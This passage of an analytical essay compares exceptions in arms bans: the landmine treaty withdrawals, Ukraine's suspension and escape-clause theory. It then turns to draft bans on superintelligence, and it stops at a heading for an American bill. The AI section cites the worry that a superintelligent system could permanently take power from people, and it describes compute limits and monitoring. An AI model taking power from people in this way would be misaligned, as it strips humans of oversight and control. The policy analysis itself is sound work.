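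Finland destroyed about a million mines while it was a member and plans to start making a million new ones in 2028. Lithuania has begun talks with Poland and Ukraine about producing mines, according to the Polish news report *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób. Polska wycofała się z kluczowego traktatu* (Portal Obronny). Latvia reportedly wants to buy mines with EU money.

It is unclear how much these mines would help. Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International, quoted by Portal Obronny, complains that during Poland's withdrawal nobody presented data showing that antipersonnel mines had stopped Russian troops. Inna Zavorotko and Oleksii Plotnikov, military lawyers at Ukraine's defence ministry, take the opposite view in *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine’s Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025), a personal article published by the Lieber Institute. They say that Ukrainians watched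 Russian mines stall their army's offensive and don't believe campaigners who call the weapon ineffective. But Russian minefields also contained antitank mines, which the treaty permits, so the stalled offensive is weak evidence about what antipersonnel mines add.

### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine could not withdraw from the treaty as the five states had, because it was already at war. It had joined in 2006 with about 6.4 million mines left over from the Soviet period. It missed its 2010 deadline for destroying them but had reduced the number to about 3.4 million by 2020. In letters to the UN in 2016 and 2018, it asked what a party should do when a state outside the treaty attacks it with mines, but according to Zavorotko and Plotnikov, it received no answer.

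President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawal on 29 June 2025, but withdrawal could not have taken effect until the war ended. Parliament therefore chose suspension, with 299 of the 334 members present in favour. Ukraine notified the UN on 18 July. Its notice, *Ukraine* (United Nations, 2025), relies on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties without naming an article.

The bill and its explanatory note base the argument on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. That article lets a state withdraw from a treaty or suspend it after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis of the state's consent, and the change must radically transform what it still has to do under the treaty. The World Court has applied this rule narrowly. When Hungary invoked it in the dispute over its Danube dams, the Court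 rejected it along with Hungary's plea of necessity.

Ukraine says it did not foresee a war with Russia when it joined the landmine treaty, because it relied on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it. It adds that Russia has gained an unequal advantage by using mines on a massive scale, and that Russian leaders have said they intend to exterminate Ukrainians as a nation. If that is accurate, Ukraine is the closest real case to the invaded state described earlier, although landmines are far less destructive than nuclear bombs.

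Human Rights Watch, which campaigned for the ban, replied in a 2025 legal paper that the treaty applies "under any circumstances" and that Ukraine could have foreseen fighting some war, even if not this one. Robert Kolb is less sure. In the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026), he says the test is whether the parties actually foresaw the change, not whether they could have. He thinks Ukraine might argue that it never foresaw being at such a disadvantage against an enemy willing to use mines. But if the parties did foresee that situation and made no provision for it, they evidently didn't consider it a reason to stop obeying the treaty.

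The negotiating history seems to settle this point against Ukraine. According to Responsible Statecraft, delegates in 1997 considered and rejected a proposal to allow suspension during conflicts with states outside the treaty, so they had foreseen almost exactly this problem. Ukraine would also have trouble meeting the requirement of a radical transformation, because a promise not to lay mines demands the same conduct in war as in peace. War makes that promise much harder to keep, but the negotiators knew this when they wrote the treaty.

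Human Rights Watch also argues that Ukraine cannot use Article 62 at all, because Article 73 of the Vienna Convention leaves aside questions that arise from an outbreak of hostilities between states. This objection is weaker than it first appears, because it would rule out Ukraine's chosen argument without showing that other law forbids suspension. The International Law Commission's 2011 articles on the effects of armed conflict allow a state defending itself to suspend treaties incompatible with its right of self-defence. However, the Commission's commentary does not extend this to treaties that states designed for armed conflict, and it is hard to describe the ban on using mines as anything else.

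Kolb thinks the power to withdraw may include the power to suspend, but the limits on withdrawal would then apply to suspension too, and Ukraine would have to wait until the war ended. Even if Russia belonged to the treaty, its breaches probably wouldn't allow Ukraine to suspend, because a party may not suspend humanitarian protections in response to another party's violations. Kolb concludes that Ukraine remains bound, though he has some doubt about Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. The Convention also requires a state to notify the other parties and deal with their objections first, so a suspension could not begin at once.

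Austria, Belgium, Colombia, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland were among the states that formally objected. The UN left the dispute to the parties, who resolved it at their meeting in Geneva in December 2025. In the meeting's final report, quoted in NPA's *States Parties Affirm*, they stated that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation and consequently its obligations". They called on Ukraine, "as a State Party", to keep working within the treaty. The parties did not punish Ukraine, and Zavorotko and Plotnikov had argued beforehand that the meeting had no power to rule on violations.

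Eleven months later, *Landmine Monitor* reported that Ukraine was using and producing antipersonnel mines, including 3D-printed mines and mines dropped by drones, in violation of the treaty. The use and production had probably begun before the suspension. According to UN News, the previous edition had found indications of new Ukrainian use in 2024 and 2025. The Russian state agency TASS quotes the 2026 edition, in *Kiev produces, uses prohibited mines in breach of its commitments*, as saying that information about production by Ukrainian "companies and individuals" had been emerging since 2024. If so, the suspension gave Ukraine a legal argument for what Ukrainians were already doing.

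The report counts at least 6,929 people killed or injured worldwide in 2025 by mines and other explosives left over from war, the most since 2020. Where their status was known, 84 percent were civilians. Ukraine accounted for 275 of the casualties, according to an AFP article published by Boursorama. These figures don't separate the victims of Ukrainian mines from those of Russian ones, so they can't be used to measure the harm done by Ukraine's own mines.

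### Did the ban fail, or did it work?

A critic of absolute bans would say that the mine ban failed as soon as its members thought they needed the weapon. Five states that feared Russia left, and Ukraine, already under attack, stopped complying. An exception might have kept the five in the treaty, which would still have required them to clear their minefields after a war and not to export mines.

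However, the exception would have had to be very broad. The proposal that negotiators rejected in 1997 would have suited Ukraine, but the other five are at peace and want mines in storage before anyone attacks. In 2025 Finland decided to leave, and it doesn't expect to start production until 2028, so permission that began with an invasion would probably come too late. To satisfy these governments, the treaty would have had to allow permanent stockpiles for any member that feared a neighbour outside it. That would have resembled the exception for Korea that negotiators refused the United States, but many more countries could have claimed it.

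Fear of Russia also doesn't fully explain the exits. Norway borders Russia and belongs to NATO, but it stayed in the treaty and objected to Ukraine's suspension. Its border is much shorter than Finland's, so the comparison isn't perfect. Still, it suggests that a threatened government can decide differently under the same rules.

A defender of the treaty would say that it worked much as intended. The five withdrawing states gave their reasons publicly and waited six months, and the production that Finland and Poland have announced comes after their exits. The other parties rejected the claim that a member can stop complying during a war. Three countries joined in 2025 and 2026, one of them, Lebanon, during a conflict, and the treaty still has 162 parties.

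This defence relies too much on formal acts. None of the five governments reversed its decision to withdraw during the notice period, and Ukraine has reportedly continued to use mines since the Geneva decision. Parties can reaffirm a rule no matter how often one of them breaks it, so their statement alone doesn't show that the ban restrains anyone.

Cabinet papers from Helsinki, Warsaw and the Baltic capitals would be better evidence. The critic's case would be much stronger if they showed that a government would have stayed in the treaty in return for a right to use mines only after an invasion, and weaker if they showed that nothing short of peacetime stockpiles would have been enough. Historians could also compare how many mines Ukraine laid with how many its commanders wanted to lay, to see whether the treaty had limited their use. Ukraine promised in its explanatory note to return to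 full compliance once the threat has passed. If it then destroys its remaining mines, the defender will have a good example of a ban that survived a serious breach. But if other members at war claim suspensions despite the Geneva decision, the critic will have the stronger argument.

### Whether the wartime bar encourages early exit

If a treaty bars governments from leaving during a war, they have a reason to leave before one. Suppose ten members each face a one-in-ten chance of invasion over the next decade, and each wants mines only if it is invaded. If they could leave immediately when a war began, about one would do so. If they had to decide in peacetime, all ten might leave, though only about one would be invaded. But any member that stayed would still be bound during an invasion, when the ban matters most to civilians.

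The five withdrawals fit this pattern, since all five states left while they still could. But they also wanted to stockpile mines in peacetime, which the treaty forbids regardless of its rules on leaving, and this was probably a stronger reason to withdraw than the bar. Even without the bar, a state that waited for an invasion would have had to give six months' notice and then obtain mines, which take time to produce, so a worried government already had good reason to leave early.

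The bar made more difference to Ukraine. Without it, a withdrawal notice sent on 18 July 2025 would have taken effect the following January, and using mines after that would not have violated the treaty. Instead, Ukraine remained a member and claimed a power that the other parties say doesn't exist. The bar may thus have helped cause an open breach when Ukraine could otherwise have left lawfully. Human Rights Watch worried that governments might claim the same power under other treaties that protect civilians in war.

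Kolb wonders whether strict rules on leaving will also discourage states from joining humanitarian treaties. Lebanon's decision to join during a conflict is one counterexample, and governments that stay out rarely say which article deterred them. Dropping the bar on wartime withdrawal would help aggressors as well as victims. A party could give notice on the day it invaded another state and, if the war lasted longer than six months, lawfully lay mines for the rest of it.

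## When an exception is exploited and when it is empty

A worried government can obey a ban, use an exception if there is one, leave the treaty or break it, and its choice depends partly on what it would lose by each option. Political scientists have developed a theory of this choice, mostly by studying trade. They conclude that an exception can strengthen a treaty as long as governments have to give something up to use it. Several of their assumptions fail when a state faces destruction, which helps explain why the same exception can be both empty and exploitable.

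### The theory of escape clauses

An escape clause lets a country temporarily stop honouring part of an agreement without violating or leaving it. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, explain why governments want such clauses. A government that has promised low tariffs may later face pressure from a domestic industry hurt by a surge of imports, and nobody can predict when this pressure will come or how strong it will be. Without an escape clause, the government has to resist the industry or break the agreement, and a breach may end cooperation permanently.

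George Downs and David Rocke offered one solution in *Optimal Imperfection?* (1995). As Rosendorff and Milner summarize it, governments that are unsure about their own politics agree to punish violations only for a limited time, which leads to less cooperation than harsher punishment would. With an escape clause, a country instead breaks the rule openly, accepts a penalty and then obeys the rule again. The others tolerate this because they may want to do the same one day.

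In Rosendorff and Milner's model, a government compares what it would gain by breaking the rule in a given period with *k*, the penalty for using the clause. If *k* is no higher than a ceiling, *K*, the government obeys when the gain is smaller than *k* and uses the clause when the gain is larger. At *K*, accepting the penalty and staying in the agreement is as attractive to the government as cheating and losing the agreement forever. If *k* is above *K*, the government cheats when the gain is also above *K* and otherwise obeys.

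The penalty therefore has to be moderate. If it is very low, governments use the clause all the time and the agreement achieves little. If it is above *K*, nobody uses the clause, and the first severe shock ends the agreement.

World trade law offers some evidence for this. Article XIX of the GATT lets a country restrict imports that seriously injure its producers, but for decades the country had to compensate the exporters or face retaliation. Governments used it 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used the rules against dumping (exporting goods at unfairly low prices), which don't require compensation, more than 2,000 times after 1970. Negotiators later made Article XIX easier to use by ruling out retaliation for the first three years of a restriction.

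However, a penalty may not be the only way to prevent abuse. In *Flexibility in International Agreements*, Helfer reports the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc's finding that compensation and retaliation gradually came to play a trivial role under Article XIX. Governments instead had to show that they met certain conditions, and other countries could challenge their claims. This is encouraging for a weapons treaty, because it is hard to say what would compensate a country if its neighbour acquired a new bomb.

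Escape clauses are fairly uncommon. In the random sample of treaties used in Koremenos's *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (2016), 19 percent have an escape clause, 70 percent allow withdrawal, and only about 6 percent have neither and no end date. Rosendorff and Milner note that arms control treaties often lack escape clauses. They suggest that leaders face fewer unexpected demands at home over arms control than over trade, because the public and interest groups pay less attention to it and the armed forces can shape the treaties during negotiations. Their account is plausible for the Soviet-American missile treaties but explains less about the landmine ban, since Ukraine's difficulty came from an invasion rather than from demands at home.

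### Why the theory fits survival badly

The theory depends on a government wanting to return to the agreement. A country accepts its penalty this year because it hopes for many more years of trade. A government that expects its state to disappear if it obeys has no such future to protect by obeying. Losing its reputation or trading partners matters only if the state survives, and the state may be able to survive only if the government breaks the rule.

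Rosendorff and Milner also treat the political pressures on the two countries as independent. They say their main result would still hold if the same shock, such as a rise in the price of a raw material, hit both. In a security crisis the pressures are more closely linked, because one country's use of the clause can itself create an emergency for the other. If India and Pakistan belonged to a nuclear ban and Pakistan invoked an exception, India would have a much stronger claim to invoke it the next day.

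Tariffs are also easy to see and to reverse. A country can raise one for three years and then remove it, but it cannot undo a nuclear strike, and a country that has built a bomb still knows how to make one after destroying it. A tariff has to be public to work, while a weapons programme may be more useful if it is secret.

### An illustrative model

The numbers in this model are invented and only illustrate how the parts of the problem fit together. *Efficient Breach of International Agreements* (1994) takes from the economics of contracts the rule that a party breaks a promise when breaking it costs less than keeping it. Under that rule, a government in the model builds the forbidden weapon when its gain exceeds the penalty it expects.

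Suppose a government values the survival of its state at 1,000 points. An enemy is invading, and the state has a 10 percent chance of surviving without the weapon and a 60 percent chance with it, so the weapon is worth 500 points. Under an absolute ban, other governments would impose sanctions that amount to a loss of 100 points, but only a state that survives can suffer them, so the expected penalty is 60. If the treaty has an exception, the only penalty is the burden of giving public notice and admitting inspectors, which amounts to 20 points, and the expected penalty is 12.

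Another government is in no danger but wants the weapon so it can intimidate a neighbour, and it values being able to do so at 80 points. It claims to face an emergency. Since its survival is not in doubt, it expects to bear any penalty in full.

| | True emergency | False emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the weapon | 500 | 80 |
| Expected penalty under an absolute ban | 60 | 100 |
| Does the government build it? | Yes | No |
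| Expected penalty with the exception | 12 | 20 |
| Does the government build it? | Yes | Yes |

A last-resort exception changes only the behaviour of governments that lie about being in danger, because a government in real danger will build the weapon whether or not the treaty allows it. For the endangered government, the exception only makes the consequences milder afterwards.

Harsher sanctions would do little to change this. To deter the endangered state, the penalty would have to exceed 833 points, or about five-sixths of the value of surviving. If the state were certain to be destroyed without the weapon, only a penalty at least as bad as destruction would deter it, and other governments are very unlikely to impose one.

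The parties could raise the penalty for using the exception to 90 points, which would deter the liar. But the endangered state would then save only 6 points by using the exception instead of breaking the ban. Under these assumptions, a single penalty for all claims either encourages false ones or gives honest governments almost no benefit.

The model also assumes that other governments will punish a state that has the weapon, but they may be afraid to. If they dared to impose only 50 points of sanctions, the dishonest government would build the weapon even under an absolute ban. In that case the exception would not cause the violation, but it would still reduce the penalty and make the violation easier to defend in public.

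Pelc (2016) reaches a similar conclusion in *The Great Recession and Beyond* without using a model of this kind. He argues that legal design can do little to change what governments do in extraordinary circumstances. He sees exceptions as a way to identify genuine necessity and to keep the actions taken during it from spilling over into normal times. An exception that is empty while the enemy is advancing could therefore still matter before and after the war.

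### What an exception can still do

Before the war, an exception may persuade more states to join. Helfer compares such clauses to insurance, because a government risks less by joining a treaty that it can adjust later. Suppose a government in the model sees a 5 percent chance of a true emergency. If it would break the ban in that emergency anyway, the exception is worth only 2.4 points, because it lowers the penalty. If it would obey the ban and probably perish, the exception is worth 24.4 points, because the government could then build the weapon lawfully.

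So the exception is about ten times as attractive to a government that takes its promises seriously as to one that doesn't. This limits the claim that an exception is empty, which assumes that every government would break the law to survive. Walzer doubted that every desperate person would break a moral rule. If some governments would obey the law even when their survival was at stake, the exception changes what they do in an emergency as well as whether they join.

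However, an exception that protects one member can put its neighbours at risk. Helfer notes that states have less reason to invest in obeying a treaty if they fear that others will use its exceptions to avoid compliance. A country that mainly fears a neighbour might refuse to join a ban that the neighbour can easily escape. In *Never Let Me Go*, Huikuri and Shim (2024) find a related tension in investment treaties. They argue that how strictly a treaty limits exit depends both on how uncertain governments are about domestic politics and on how hard it is for them to trust each other's promises. An exception to a weapons ban could attract states that fear invasion but deter those that fear cheating, and theory alone cannot determine which group is larger.

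An exception can also keep a party under inspection. Unlike the five states that left the landmine ban, a state that uses an exception remains a member, so the treaty can require it to report what it is building, admit inspectors and destroy the weapon once the danger has passed. Many disarmament treaties would already have an organization that could send inspectors. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of Koremenos's book, reports that 63 percent of the disarmament agreements in her sample give an intergovernmental organization a role in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements.

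But a government at war has good reason to keep inspectors away, because an enemy that learns where the weapon is may bomb the site. Afterwards, the government could resist a duty to disarm by saying that the invader might return, as it could under a plea of necessity.

Finally, a public procedure can help separate honest governments from dishonest ones. Human rights treaties let governments suspend some rights during a national emergency, and Helfer describes a study he co-authored on how they did so between 1976 and 2007. The governments most likely to use this power were stable democracies whose courts and voters could hold them to account. They usually said which rights they were suspending and for how long. Governments that faced little accountability at home generally gave no such information, and they kept suspensions in place for several years in a row.

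In a second study, Eric Neumayer found that autocracies violated more rights during declared emergencies, including some that the treaties never allow them to suspend, but he found no such increase in democracies. Helfer concludes that these clauses seem to "matter least where they are needed most." The honest governments mainly had to convince audiences at home. Courts and voters have much less to examine when a weapons programme is secret, so an outside body would have to do more of the checking.

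If such a body exists, the parties no longer have to impose the same penalty on everyone. Suppose a government loses 20 points if the reviewers accept its claim and 100 if they reject it. The dishonest government in the model, which values the weapon at 80 points, will give up if the reviewers reject more than three-quarters of false claims. Rejecting an honest government's claim by mistake would be unfair but would not leave it defenceless, because a state with 500 points to gain would build the weapon despite the 100-point penalty.

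Rejecting three-quarters of false claims may be realistic for some dangers but not others. Satellites can show whether an army is massing on a border. It is much harder to establish that the army's commanders intend to exterminate a population, or that the government making the claim did not provoke the crisis itself. A government that wants a weapon can threaten its neighbour and then cite the neighbour's reaction as the emergency. Escape clauses in trade agreements create a similar incentive, because an industry that knows lobbying can trigger the clause has a reason to lobby harder.

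### The problem of preparation

So far the model has assumed that a government can build the weapon as soon as it decides to. In reality it needs time, and the emergency may not leave enough. Let *L* be the time needed to make the weapon from nothing, *N* the time between the first clear warning and the moment when it would be too late, and *s* the time that a party saves through its head start. An exception for development is usable only if

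*N* ≥ *L* − *s*.

Suppose the weapon takes 60 months to make from nothing and a country has 12 months of warning before an invasion. A country with a few physicists and no reactors has a head start of 6 months. It needs another 54, so the exception is useless to it, however genuine the danger. A country with a large civilian nuclear industry has a head start of 54 months and can finish the weapon 6 months before the invasion.

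The head start that makes the exception usable in an emergency also makes sudden cheating possible when there is no emergency. Let *R* be the time that other governments need to discover a secret programme and agree on how to respond, and suppose that this is 9 months. They would be ready to act about 45 months before the poorer country finished its weapon, but 3 months after the richer one did.

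An exception is both usable and safe only when

*R* ≤ *L* − *s* ≤ *N*.

A party must be close enough to a weapon to finish it before the danger arrives, but far enough away that others can stop it if it cheats. With these numbers, it would have to be 9 to 12 months from a weapon, which means a head start of 48 to 51 months. If the invasion gave only 6 months of warning, no head start would meet both conditions.

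Better inspections would help by reducing *R*, and better intelligence about an invader by increasing *N*. But treaty drafters cannot easily place every member within a range of a few months. Countries have different industries for reasons unrelated to the treaty, and their head starts grow as engineers learn and equipment improves. A limit on the enriched uranium a country may hold would reduce the largest head starts but would not give the poorest countries a usable exception.

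A secret head start also shortens the warning time when the danger is a neighbour's own weapon. Suppose two rivals are each 10 months from a bomb. If one starts secretly and the other finds out 4 months later, the second has 6 months before its rival finishes but needs 10 to build its own. Each government knows this, so each has a reason to start first, even if neither wants to. An exception meant for the victim of cheating would come too late, and the preparations it encouraged would make both countries more nervous.

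### Who decides whether the danger is real

Koremenos notes that treaties with escape clauses differ in whether a country needs approval to use them. A weapons ban could let each party decide for itself whether the exception applies, require a council's approval beforehand, or let the party act and have a court or expert body review its claim later.

| Who decides | Speed | Likely errors | Risk of abuse |
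|---|---|---|---|
| The party itself | Immediate | Acts on exaggerated fears | High, unless using the exception is costly |
| A council, beforehand | Weeks or months, or never if a member can block it | Refuses or delays in real emergencies | Low, unless the council favours an ally |
| A court or expert body, afterwards | Immediate start, slow verdict | Fewer, because more evidence is available | Moderate, since the weapon may already exist |

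Maruyama (2023), a former general counsel to the US Trade Representative, proposes combining a self-judging exception in trade agreements with a penalty. No court would examine a government's security claim, but countries harmed by its trade restrictions could immediately retaliate with their own. He offers this as a compromise the American government might accept. In a weapons treaty, retaliation in kind would mean building the banned weapon, so one false claim could release every member from the ban. The parties would have to agree on economic penalties instead, and they would probably hesitate to impose them on a large trading partner or an ally.

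Pelc argues against loose exceptions because he finds that historically they have fared badly when governments stopped using them, not because governments abused them. His main modern example is the security exception in the GATT, which he says governments avoided even when this meant being found in violation. He argues that governments value strict conditions because meeting them shows that a claim is genuine. But his book came out in 2016, before the American steel tariffs, and Japan for decades used its loosely worded right to issue whaling permits. A self-judging clause may fall into disuse where governments care about appearing honest to each other, but a government that badly wants a weapon may not care enough about that.

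Approval beforehand should prevent more abuse, although much depends on the wording. Under the postwar Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates, a country needed the International Monetary Fund's approval to change its exchange rate by more than about 10 percent. The condition for approval was a "fundamental disequilibrium", a term that even economists could not define. Rosendorff and Milner say that countries often invoked this exception and that the vague wording limited cooperation. A council asked to confirm a threat to "supreme interests" would have a similar difficulty.

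A council also takes time to decide. If a party must wait *A* months for approval before it starts work, the exception is usable only when *N* ≥ *A* + *L* − *s*. The country that is 6 months from a weapon and has 12 months of warning could wait up to 6 months for an answer. But the invader would learn of the plan from the application and might attack sooner.

Later review avoids the delay and gives the reviewers better evidence, but it may be too strict to be of much use. Public Citizen, an American campaign group critical of trade agreements, examined 48 attempts by governments to defend their measures under the general exceptions in world trade law, which cover aims such as protecting health. It found that 46 had failed. Some of those governments may have been disguising protectionism, so the count doesn't show how many deserved to win. But a government that expected to lose that often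 would treat the exception as nearly empty.

Reviewers also face mixed motives. A frightened government may want a bomb for protection and also welcome the prestige. *The Political Economy of WTO Exceptions* (2022) proposes that trade courts accept a measure if its main purpose is one that the exception allows, even if the government also wanted to protect an industry. This is more realistic than demanding pure motives, but it would be hard to apply to weapons because the best evidence of a government's main purpose is usually secret. The World Court's approach to whaling may be easier to apply. For example, reviewers could ask whether a state that says it needs a few bombs to stop an army is also developing intercontinental missiles.

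Drafters can combine these methods. A treaty could let a party start work on the day it gives notice, provided it admits inspectors immediately and stops if a council does not confirm the emergency within 60 days. A dishonest country 54 months from a weapon would gain very little from those 60 days, but one only two months away would have finished by the time the council voted.

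## Exceptions in proposed bans on advanced AI

No treaty bans the development of advanced AI, so exceptions to such a ban exist only in drafts, bills and company policies. The drafts and bills let some AI work continue, such as medical research, but their published texts and summaries do not allow a country in extreme danger to build superintelligence. Some AI companies' policies come closer to a last-resort exception, because they relax the company's own safety commitments when a rival moves ahead.

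### The case for a ban and the case against it

People who want to prohibit superintelligence mostly fear losing control of it. Engineers create an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers through automated training, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they can't yet read the result well enough to know what goals it will pursue. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that a system far more capable than people could permanently take power from them, and that human extinction would be a plausible result. The paper considers even a 10 percent chance of this unacceptable. It cites a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least those odds to an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

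Des Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, argues that all governments should in principle be able to agree on a ban, because no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that nobody can control.

So far they haven't. President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), and his administration stresses American competitiveness in AI. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposal would sacrifice useful technology, give up the American lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. Some critics think a short pause would be enough, because AI systems could soon do the research needed to make AI safe. Others think society can build defences against AI, as it does against other dangerous technologies.

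Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be unable or unwilling to solve the problem, and that attackers may stay ahead of defenders. These replies show that the alternatives are risky, but not that they would fail. The replies will mainly persuade someone who already thinks the chance of extinction is substantial.

### What the MIRI agreement forbids

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that eventually includes nearly every country. According to MIRI's *Summary*, Article I of their draft bars members from developing or deploying superintelligence, or letting anyone in their jurisdiction work towards it.

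Nobody knows how much training would produce a superintelligence, so the agreement also bans measurable steps towards one, defined by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A training run above 10²² operations needs approval and monitoring, and the agreement prohibits any run above 10²⁴. For further training of an existing model, the limit is 10²³.

These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ by 2025. A country could therefore break the agreement without coming close to superintelligence, and an exception that let it exceed the limits in an emergency would not necessarily let it build superintelligence.

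Members must also move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen of them running at half speed would need about 15 days to reach the agreement's monitoring threshold and about four years to reach the prohibited one, so cheating with a small hidden cluster would be slow.

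However, researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Scher and colleagues estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, which is below even the monitoring threshold. Any fixed limit has this weakness, including the global cap on computing power used to develop an AI system, which is the main provision of a 2023 draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil. Because of this weakness, MIRI's agreement also restricts research into better training methods and chips, while leaving researchers free to work on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis.

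### Training runs that officials may exempt

The agreement creates a Coalition Technical Body that monitors training and may authorize specialized runs for purposes such as safety or medicine. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related proposal from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, allows exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the treaty organization's director considers safe. Each exemption needs a two-thirds vote of a 15-member council and can cover runs above 10²⁴ operations.

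These exemptions depend on the work being safe, whereas a last-resort exception depends on a party being in danger. They are closer to the Biological Weapons Convention's allowance for vaccine research, except that outsiders must approve them in advance, so a government could not issue its own permits the way Japan did for whaling. Inspectors would still have to notice if a large medical model was developing many capabilities outside medicine.

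The book's draft also makes it harder to disguise a forbidden project. If a country exceeds the training limits without authorization, the other parties may assume that it is trying to build superintelligence, even if it says it wanted a model for cancer research.

The two drafts give the power to approve exemptions to different countries. In MIRI's agreement, an Executive Council initially made up of the United States and China decides unanimously, and either can veto the technical body's decisions. Each would need the other's consent to exempt itself, but together they could exempt almost anything without a vote by the other members. In the book's draft, the council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. The permanent members have no veto, so an exemption could pass even if the United States and China both opposed it.

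Both drafts let the director change the training limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. In the book's draft, the director may do this when "inaction poses a security risk". The clause seems intended for lowering a limit after a discovery makes smaller training runs dangerous, although its wording doesn't expressly rule out raising one.

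Neither draft gives a threatened country a right to build superintelligence first. Scher and colleagues recognize that leaders might have to weigh the risk that a secret project will succeed against the risk of "nullifying the agreement and building ASI themselves", but they propose no clause for that situation. A leader who decided to build it would have to break the agreement, leave it or persuade the other members to end it.

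### Leaving without the chips

A state that leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty can keep the reactors it built as a member. MIRI's agreement is meant to prevent the equivalent for AI. Under Article XV, a member must give 12 months' notice before withdrawing. During that time, the technical body and the Executive Council may act to ensure that the departing state does not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence, and the state must cooperate.

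Under the draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, this would require the state to place under approved control, or permanently disable, all chip clusters above the hardware limit and equipment for making advanced chips. The state would also have to claim that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests, wording also used in nuclear treaties.

If these rules worked, withdrawal would no longer be a delayed exception, because a state that left would lose the means to build what the agreement forbids. Leaving would be very expensive, since the same chips run ordinary AI services. This may also make joining less attractive. An American president would have to accept that leaving could mean handing over or destroying the country's largest data centres. The Executive Council's unanimity rule is a further problem, because unless prevented, the United States or China could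 veto measures against itself during its notice period.

A government that believed its survival was at stake might give notice and then refuse to surrender its chips. The other members could then respond only with sanctions or, as a last resort, force, which Article XII allows. Even a state that surrendered its chips would keep its researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to contribute to the restricted research, but a country that employed many of them would have a head start.

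Members also keep their chips while they remain in the agreement. Scher and colleagues admit that a country might therefore be able to break the agreement and build superintelligence quickly. If the parties instead dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to intervene. Scher and colleagues chose the riskier arrangement so that people could keep using current AI.

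### A ban that lasts until it is safe to build

In October 2025 a public statement, which tens of thousands of people eventually signed, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Scher and colleagues report that the prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that people could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported building it. MIRI's agreement is also temporary, though it might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest ending it once researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), experts agree on methods that would work for superintelligence, and governments have strong controls on misuse. They would also want the countries to build superintelligence through a single, globally monitored project.

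A ban with an end date or an ending condition can still be absolute while it lasts. An ending condition lifts the ban for everyone once building is safe enough, whereas a last-resort exception lets one party build while it is still dangerous, because that party thinks it is in more danger if it doesn't. Suppose a country learns that a rival is six months from superintelligence, and scientists still don't know how to control it. Under the October statement, the country would have to hold back, however frightened it was. If scientists later found a solution and the public approved, the ban would end for both countries.

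A government could still exploit an ending condition. The statement is a public appeal and doesn't appoint anyone to decide whether scientists agree or the public has accepted the idea. If a treaty copied its wording, a government that wanted to build could cite friendly scientists and a favourable poll, then decide for itself that the condition had been met. MIRI's agreement avoids this by requiring the whole Executive Council to support an amendment before any fundamental change. The United States and China could each keep the ban in force, even if the other thought it was time to build.

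### The British draft

On 8 September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in Britain. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that a non-profit called ControlAI drafted the bill, and that bills from individual members very rarely become law. Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the government won't support the bill but is exploring narrower measures on national security risks. Sobel argues that the bill will at least compel the government to confront the threat, and he wants AI safety on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

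ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft behind Sobel's proposal, would ban superintelligence, which it defines as any AI system that could seriously damage British security by overcoming the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. Anyone who develops such a system, intentionally or by recklessly ignoring the risk, could go to prison for life.

Under the draft, someone accused of intentionally developing such a system can't defend the project by showing that it had a beneficial purpose, followed a voluntary safety code or was part of research for something else. The ban also binds the Crown (the government), with no exemption for the army or the intelligence agencies.

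It does contain a defence for people who become involved by accident. They must show that they didn't intend to take part, couldn't reasonably have known they were doing so and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. A developer who fails to take the precautions that ministers prescribe commits a lesser offence, and can plead a reasonable excuse only to that offence.

The emergency powers in the draft only add restrictions. If an AI system poses a material risk to national security, a minister can order its developer to stop work for up to six months at a time, even if the developer has broken no law. The government must also plan for someone abroad being about to build a superintelligence. The plans must cover the military response, continuity of government and cooperation with allies, but they do not include permission for Britain to build its own superintelligence in response.

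Pressure for an exception might come from military projects that fall far short of superintelligence. The draft also bans work designed to materially improve an AI system's ability to carry out cyberattacks or develop weapons with little human control. Officials who wanted such a system to disrupt an invader's computers could commit a crime by starting work on one. A government that feared war would probably ask Parliament to change the law, which takes only a majority vote.

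### The American bill

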